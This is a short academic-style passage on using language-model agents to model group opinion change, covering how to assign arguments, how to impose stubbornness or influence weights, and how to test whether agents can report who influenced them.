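Writing a theory as instructions for agents can expose what the theory leaves out. For example, telling agents to "be open to new arguments" is not enough to implement persuasive arguments theory, because the modeller must also decide which agent knows which argument. Equation-based models require the same decision, but with language-model agents the modeller can then test whether that distribution of arguments still produces a shift when members choose their own words and may fail to mention what they know.

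Agents whose opinions follow an imposed rule are useful for testing research methods, because the experimenter knows the true mechanism. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that its method could recover each agent's assigned stubbornness from what the agents said. Researchers could also give agents known influence weights, let them talk, and then ask them who had influenced them. If their answers did not reveal the weights even in this artificial case, that would be a reason to check the questionnaires in Friedkin's experiments more closely, though success with agents would not show that people remember their influences accurately.
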